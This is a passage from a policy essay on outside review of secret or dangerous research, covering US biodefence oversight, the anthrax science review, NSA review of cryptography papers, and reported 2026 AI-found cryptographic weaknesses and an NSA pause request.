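The new Department of Homeland Security took over much of the work of assessing biological threats. It set up a compliance office to check the biodefence projects it pays for against the treaty, and a group of its own senior officials to consider the harder cases. This was an improvement on 2001, because officials can examine a proposal before work starts and return to it later. Gerstein's *Testimony* also explained the department's approach to risky biology in public, at the 2012 Senate hearing that examined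 the bird flu papers. But the reviewers work for the department that wants the research, and outside experts have no regular place among them.

Critics had raised this problem in 2004. That February, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, deputy director of the department's planned biodefence centre at Fort Detrick, Maryland, addressed a military workshop on pest control. His slides listed the centre's intended tasks, and anyone could download them until at least April. In response, Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel argued in *Biodefense crossing the line* that some of those tasks could amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment, and that such work needed outside oversight.

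The three were unusually well qualified. Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, Spertzel had run the United Nations' biological inspections in Iraq, and Leitenberg was an academic specialist in biological weapons. Yet they had to rely on slides made for a pest control workshop to examine the government's plans.

The Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment*, from the same year, warned of a "biological security dilemma", in which a country that explores possible weapons in secret, even for defence, gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Someone could also steal the new microbes or the knowledge of how to make them. Independent reviewers might reassure other governments about a program's purpose, although a rival that distrusts Washington may not trust experts Washington has cleared.

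The department had good reason for secrecy, because threat assessment looks for weaknesses in a country's defences, and publishing them would help an attacker. That justifies requiring security clearances for reviewers, but not recruiting all of them from inside the department. A few treaty lawyers and retired weapons inspectors could have read the proposals in a guarded room and reported publicly how many they had examined and whether they had objected to any.

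### The anthrax investigation

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the laboratory work in its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which had killed five people. The bureau believed that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had sent the letters, but he killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The review mattered more than usual because no trial would test the evidence.

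Alice Gast, the president of Lehigh University, chaired the committee, and Relman, who later voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, was vice-chair. The FBI gave the committee thousands of pages, all unclassified. In the autumn of 2010 the committee sent the bureau its draft report for a security check. The FBI then produced about 500 more pages and asked to discuss them. Rush Holt, a congressman who had followed the case closely, accused the bureau of trying to steer the committee. The committee reopened its work, held another meeting and published in February 2011.

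The committee's main conclusion was that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's view that the anthrax came from a flask Ivins was responsible for, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed when it closed the case a year earlier. The department answered that it had relied on the whole investigation, not only on laboratory results. This was a fair reply, because the committee had examined only the science.

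The late disclosure affected what the committee could say. Near the end of its two-year review, it learned more about tests on samples from an overseas site, which investigators had collected to see whether al-Qaeda might be the source. Much of that material was classified. The committee could not resolve the question from what it had, and recommended a review of the classified records.

The FBI may have acted in good faith. An agency often does not know which documents matter to reviewers until it sees what they have misunderstood. But an agency that has read a draft can choose extra documents that support its case and withhold others, and reviewers without a full list of the records would not notice. Reviewers could protect themselves by getting such a list at the start, including classified titles, with a signed statement that it is complete. They could then publish the date each batch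 arrived. METR took a similar precaution in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to confirm or deny the assumptions behind its own judgement.

### Judging a paper and judging a programme

The bird flu board knew what the experiments had found, so its members could argue about actual results. But the viruses already existed and many scientists had heard about them, so the board could affect only how much more the rest of the world would learn. It could not make the work safer or ask whether a less dangerous experiment would have answered the same question. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner asked the White House why nobody had raised the danger before the experiments, as CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012) reported.

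The bird flu work could have been reviewed earlier. In 2004 a panel of the National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny in advance, and Keim thought the bird flu work matched at least two. In 2006 an NIH panel recommended research on how bird flu might come to spread between people. One member recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that the risk of misuse "didn't really surface". In 2007 the biosecurity board recommended earlier review, but scientists disliked the extra bureaucracy and the government did little.

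Experts who review research before it begins can change its design, demand precautions or refuse to fund it, but they have to predict the results. When a 2012 policy made agencies screen the research they funded, NIH looked at 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and classed 10 as a concern. Nobody can tell from those figures whether the other 775 were harmless or the screening was too lenient. Keim objected that the policy did not require disinterested reviewers.

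Since 2017 HHS has had a process for reviewing the riskiest proposals before it funds them. This is better timing than the bird flu board's late review, but outsiders can see much less of the process. The board's members, votes and reasons were public. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS tells other federal bodies, but not the public, the number of certain higher-risk projects and the precautions taken. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to publish information on the reviewers' expertise and how they apply their criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. Two bills introduced in March 2025 would create an independent board to approve funding for high-risk research, which could combine early review with some of the bird flu board's openness.

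Early review matters even more for a classified programme, because its scientists may never submit a paper to a journal or speak at a conference. Outsiders who miss the start may not get another chance to review the work unless somebody leaks it. Early review also suits the treaty question, which depends largely on the work's purpose, because a proposal normally has to state that purpose. Reviewers would still need to review the project again later, because one that begins as a vaccine test can turn into something else.

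The US framework for reviewing AI models resembles the bird flu case more than it does early review, because the review happens after the company has trained the model at great expense. Officials can learn what the model does, but it is too late to ask whether the company should build it that way. They could ask that in a review before training, but reviewers would have even less information than biologists do, because it is easier to list dangerous experiments than to forecast what a new model will be able to do.

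Before training starts, developers and reviewers could instead agree on results that would trigger another review, such as a given score on a test of hacking skill. The biosecurity board did something similar in 2012, when it said that Fouchier's paper would need further consideration if he added certain information. This would not require anyone to predict the results, but someone independent would have to see the test scores as they came in.

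## Cryptography research and the National Security Agency

American officials could only ask journals to leave details out of the bird flu papers. The NSA had accepted a similar arrangement thirty years earlier with academics who studied cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, so other people's discoveries matter to both parts of its work.

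### The first conflict

Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the serious work on codes, in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Three researchers at MIT developed RSA in 1977, and it became one of the most widely used systems for encrypting and signing messages.

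The NSA feared that foreign governments would use cryptography research to build codes it couldn't break, and that someone might publish a weakness in a code the United States relied on. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, warning that authors who presented cryptography papers at an international conference might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, and Senate investigators later accepted that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford took the threat seriously enough that Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself that October, because the students had more to lose from prosecution.

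In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, forbidding him to discuss his invention. Officials withdrew the order after the university protested. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, continued to argue publicly that unrestrained publication could do serious damage, but he also looked for a procedure that universities would accept.

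### The voluntary review of papers

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Most of its nine members came from universities or from professional societies in mathematics, computing and engineering. Hellman and Davida both belonged to it, and so did the NSA's general counsel. The group considered legal controls on publication, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary procedure:

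1. The NSA would tell researchers, as precisely as it could, which subjects worried it.
2. An author working on one of those subjects could send the agency a manuscript at the same time as she submitted it to a journal.
3. The agency would answer promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
4. If they disagreed, a committee of five could advise both sides. The NSA's director would choose two members. The president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
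5. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they liked.

The committee was a good idea because the NSA would have appointed only a minority of the people judging its request. But an author had little basis for contesting a change if the NSA's reason for wanting it was secret. Anthropic's agreement with METR provides for no comparable third party when the two disagree about a redaction.

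Davida voted against the proposal and published a dissent, *The Case Against Restraints on Nongovernmental Research in Cryptography* (1981). He thought restraints would discourage good researchers from entering the field just as banks and other businesses were starting to need strong codes. Cryptography also draws on ordinary mathematics, such as the theory of prime numbers, so it is hard to say where a sensitive subject begins. In his view, the NSA should protect its advantage by doing better research than everyone else. The rest of the group probably hoped that a voluntary scheme would make a compulsory one less likely. Congress never passed a law requiring academics to submit their papers, though the scheme may not have been the reason.

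The papers that authors submitted to the NSA, or that it asked them to change, are hard to count reliably. Journals couldn't have kept a full count because authors could deal with the agency directly, and some researchers sent it a copy when they sent one to their colleagues. Academic cryptography grew quickly in the following years, with its own annual conferences from 1981, so the review evidently didn't suppress the field. However, if an author dropped a paragraph or chose another subject because of the review, there would be no record of it.

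In the best-known case, Xerox submitted a paper in 1989 by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had read out in 1977. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. Someone who had received a copy for comment gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet. The NSA's request was less voluntary for a company than for an academic, because a tenured professor could ignore the agency with little risk, while Xerox needed export licences and sold to the government.

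### The 1996 report

The next conflict was over encryption products. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held a copy of each key for use in authorised wiretaps. American companies also couldn't freely export strong encryption. Officials defended these policies partly with classified evidence about what criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would do with better codes. Members of Congress could hear that evidence in closed briefings, but officials could only tell critics outside Congress that they would agree if they knew more.

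Congress asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, for an independent study. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired the 16-member committee. Its members included Hellman, former NSA deputy director Ann Caracristi, a former attorney general and several people from the computer industry. Thirteen members received security clearances and heard the classified case.

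In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the cleared members concluded that the debate over policy "can be carried out in a reasonable manner on an unclassified basis". They accepted that secret details often mattered to particular operations, but said people didn't need those details to understand why the government had its policy or what the policy should become.

Neither side in the dispute could have made that statement persuasively. A professor without a clearance can't say whether the secret files would change her mind, because she doesn't know what is in them. A serving official does know, but he has a reason to call the files decisive, since this spares him from having to answer her. People would probably believe him if he admitted that they weren't, but he would lose his best argument. The 13 members had read the material and didn't depend on the policy.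 Their mix of backgrounds also helped, since it was difficult to dismiss Caracristi as ignorant of intelligence or Hellman as an ally of the NSA.

The public still had to trust them, because nobody could check the finding against the secret briefings, and another group with the same access might have disagreed. But the claim was modest. Readers who accepted it could judge the committee's recommendations on public evidence and were free to reject any of them.

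### How the export rules changed

The length of a key, measured in bits, is a rough guide to the strength of a code. When the committee reported, companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The committee recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and raising the limit over time. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys.

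In October 1996 the administration agreed to allow 56-bit exports, but only for companies that promised to develop products from which the authorities could recover keys. The committee had advised against promoting key recovery aggressively before anyone had much experience with it. Officials dropped the condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 they let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

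The report was one of several causes. Software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, Congress was considering bills to relax the rules, and judges had begun to treat computer code as protected speech. The final policy also went well beyond the committee's advice. The report's particular contribution was to weaken the argument that secret evidence justified the rules. A member of Congress who wanted looser rules could now reply that 13 people had seen such evidence and thought the public could debate the policy without it.

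### What the AI companies found

In July 2026 Anthropic published two new results against cryptographic systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither affected any system in use. The company handled later discoveries differently. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

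The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had also paused its work and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. This account relies on unnamed sources, and VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied.

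On 2 December, the NSA publicly warned the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. It described the AI companies' discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, as "a significant threat". In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't at first reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet therefore already threatens information that must stay secret for years.

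Three days later, the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the federal post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

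The statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites an argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is an odd argument to include if both companies were content to stop. They may have included it because it was the only way they could disagree publicly while negotiating with the agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more willing in a podcast released the next day, saying the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

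### Rules the agency has proposed

The NSA is also considering lasting restrictions, which it has shown to the companies but not to the public. Geo News lists three. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant finding first. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in codes. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

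The 1981 procedure was much gentler than a pause or a clearance rule. It applied to a finished paper, and the author made the final decision. A pause stops the work before there is a paper, and a clearance rule would limit who may do the work. No public account of the proposals mentions a committee to hear disagreements. The companies also have more reason than a professor to comply, since the NSA decides which of their models fall under the government's pre-release review.

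A clearance rule would be particularly hard on foreigners. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and then lose the right to read it. Americans who obtained clearances could be bound to secrecy for life.

### The case for secrecy until repairs are ready

The NSA has a strong argument for keeping the findings secret for now. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser normally tells the maker privately and waits for a repair, often allowing about 90 days, before publishing the details. No single maker can repair a flaw in the mathematics of a widely used code. Banks, hospitals, phone companies and governments must each replace the code in their own systems, and some of it is built into equipment that nobody has updated for years. If the companies published their methods tomorrow, criminals and foreign agencies could start using them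 long before most of those organisations had replaced the code.

The process can still work in stages:

1. The finder privately tells the government and the people who can organise repairs.
2. They tell the public which systems to replace and how urgently, but not how the weakness works.
3. The finder publishes the method once the important systems are safe.

By early December 2026 the companies were partway through the second stage. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. But they have not named the affected codes, so outsiders have been guessing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of these guesses. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the wording of the advisory that a common family of codes based on elliptic curves was probably much weaker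 than people had thought, while RSA might serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that both were affected. Knowing which of them is right would help a bank decide what to replace first.

The third stage may be harder to reach for a code than for a browser. Replacing a code protects new messages but not those an adversary has already recorded, so publishing the method of breaking the old code could expose old secrets even after everyone has switched to the new one. This is a reason to delay publication for longer than the repairs take, but not indefinitely.

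Secrecy has kept discoveries from outsiders for a long time before. While designing a government standard in the early 1970s, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of analysing codes. They strengthened the standard against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret until academics published it independently around 1990. A mathematician at the British agency GCHQ invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973, but researchers at MIT found it independently only four years later.

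The present findings look more likely to follow the British example or to spread even faster. Two competing companies reached their results separately within months of each other. A source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly two months. If those estimates are right and also hold for cryptography, the pause has used up roughly two-thirds of the lead. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

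American intelligence officials could answer that China may not need to repeat the discovery if it can steal it. VandeHei reports that they fear this, and the companies are responsible for their own security. A smaller team with fewer files would leave less to steal. The risk of theft is the best reason for both the pause and the secrecy, because even an unpublished result can be stolen once someone has found it.

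The agency's critics have reason to suspect its motives, since a weakness that endangers American banks may also let it read foreign messages. If the NSA had the right to see findings first, it could use them before anyone else knew of them. Its behaviour so far counts somewhat against that suspicion. The NSA warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, and every organisation that follows its advice, including foreign ones, becomes harder to spy on.

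### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports the secrecy but not the pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) distinguishes being cautious about disclosing discoveries from slowing them down. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and accepts that people may need time to assess a dangerous finding and prepare for it. But people trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If experts stop trying, the code gets no stronger and its users learn less about it.

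Her argument is strongest for post-quantum codes, which the government is telling everyone to adopt quickly and which are newer than the codes they replace. On 30 November Anthropic published new research on lattices, the mathematics behind one of the leading types of post-quantum code. Goldwasser judged that the results do not endanger systems in use, because the new attack would need astronomically large quantum computers. Still, it would be much better to find a serious flaw in the new codes now than after the whole internet had adopted them, and a general halt to research makes early discovery less likely.

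She gives less attention to theft. Her distinction works well for a discovery that its finder can keep secure, but each new result on a company's servers adds to what a spy could take. Researchers might serve both aims by continuing work on the new codes under tight security while pausing work that would only make attacks on the old ones more practical. The line between the two kinds of work would sometimes be unclear, as Davida warned in 1981 about any attempt to restrict part of mathematics.

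Goldwasser also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as her article discloses. Others share her view. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts thought controls on research would harm national security.

### Who has seen the findings

No independent cryptographer appears to have publicly confirmed examining the restricted findings. American officials know about them, and British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists. Prince said that Cloudflare had been "briefed on something", but his company has to carry out repairs, and he didn't say who had briefed it or how much it was shown. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions researchers who claimed to have seen "the findings",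 which could be the lattice results that Anthropic later published. Goldwasser based her assessment on "the evidence available today" and did not claim to have seen more.

A suitable group of reviewers already exists. In late November cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose a cryptographic break, tell the people affected and plan for safer systems. Its 21 members, all serving in a personal capacity, include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, publicized the group online but said it was independent of the company. Otto (2026) found in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had not said whether its work concerned the AI discoveries, how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. The group's first statement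 was still listed as forthcoming.

Reviewers of this kind would probably have to judge results that are hard to check. Green's blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), about the results Anthropic published in July, explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running it. A result that only makes an attack faster is harder to judge. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert may still have to decide whether the theorem says what people think it says. The restricted findings seem to be of the harder kind, since the companies have not broken encryption in practice. The public must therefore rely on the two companies and the government to say how serious the weaknesses are, and all three helped decide what to disclose.

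Cleared cryptographers could examine the findings and report, as the 1996 committee did, on whether the public can debate the restrictions without knowing the findings. They might reach a different answer, because the 1996 dispute was mostly about how to balance privacy, trade and policing, and most of the relevant facts were public. The case for a pause in 2026 depends much more on secret facts, such as how close the companies are to a practical attack. Reviewers could still say whether the pause covers more research than the danger justifies without describing any methods.

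The government may not be the only one able to choose reviewers. The 2009 order covers only information tied to the government, such as through ownership or control, and a theorem found by a private company's model may not qualify unless the company was working under a government contract. Export controls could still keep out foreign reviewers, and at least five members of the review group work at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France. But unless officials have imposed an unannounced restriction, Anthropic and OpenAI could probably invite a few American academics to read the findings under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish their opinion of the danger.
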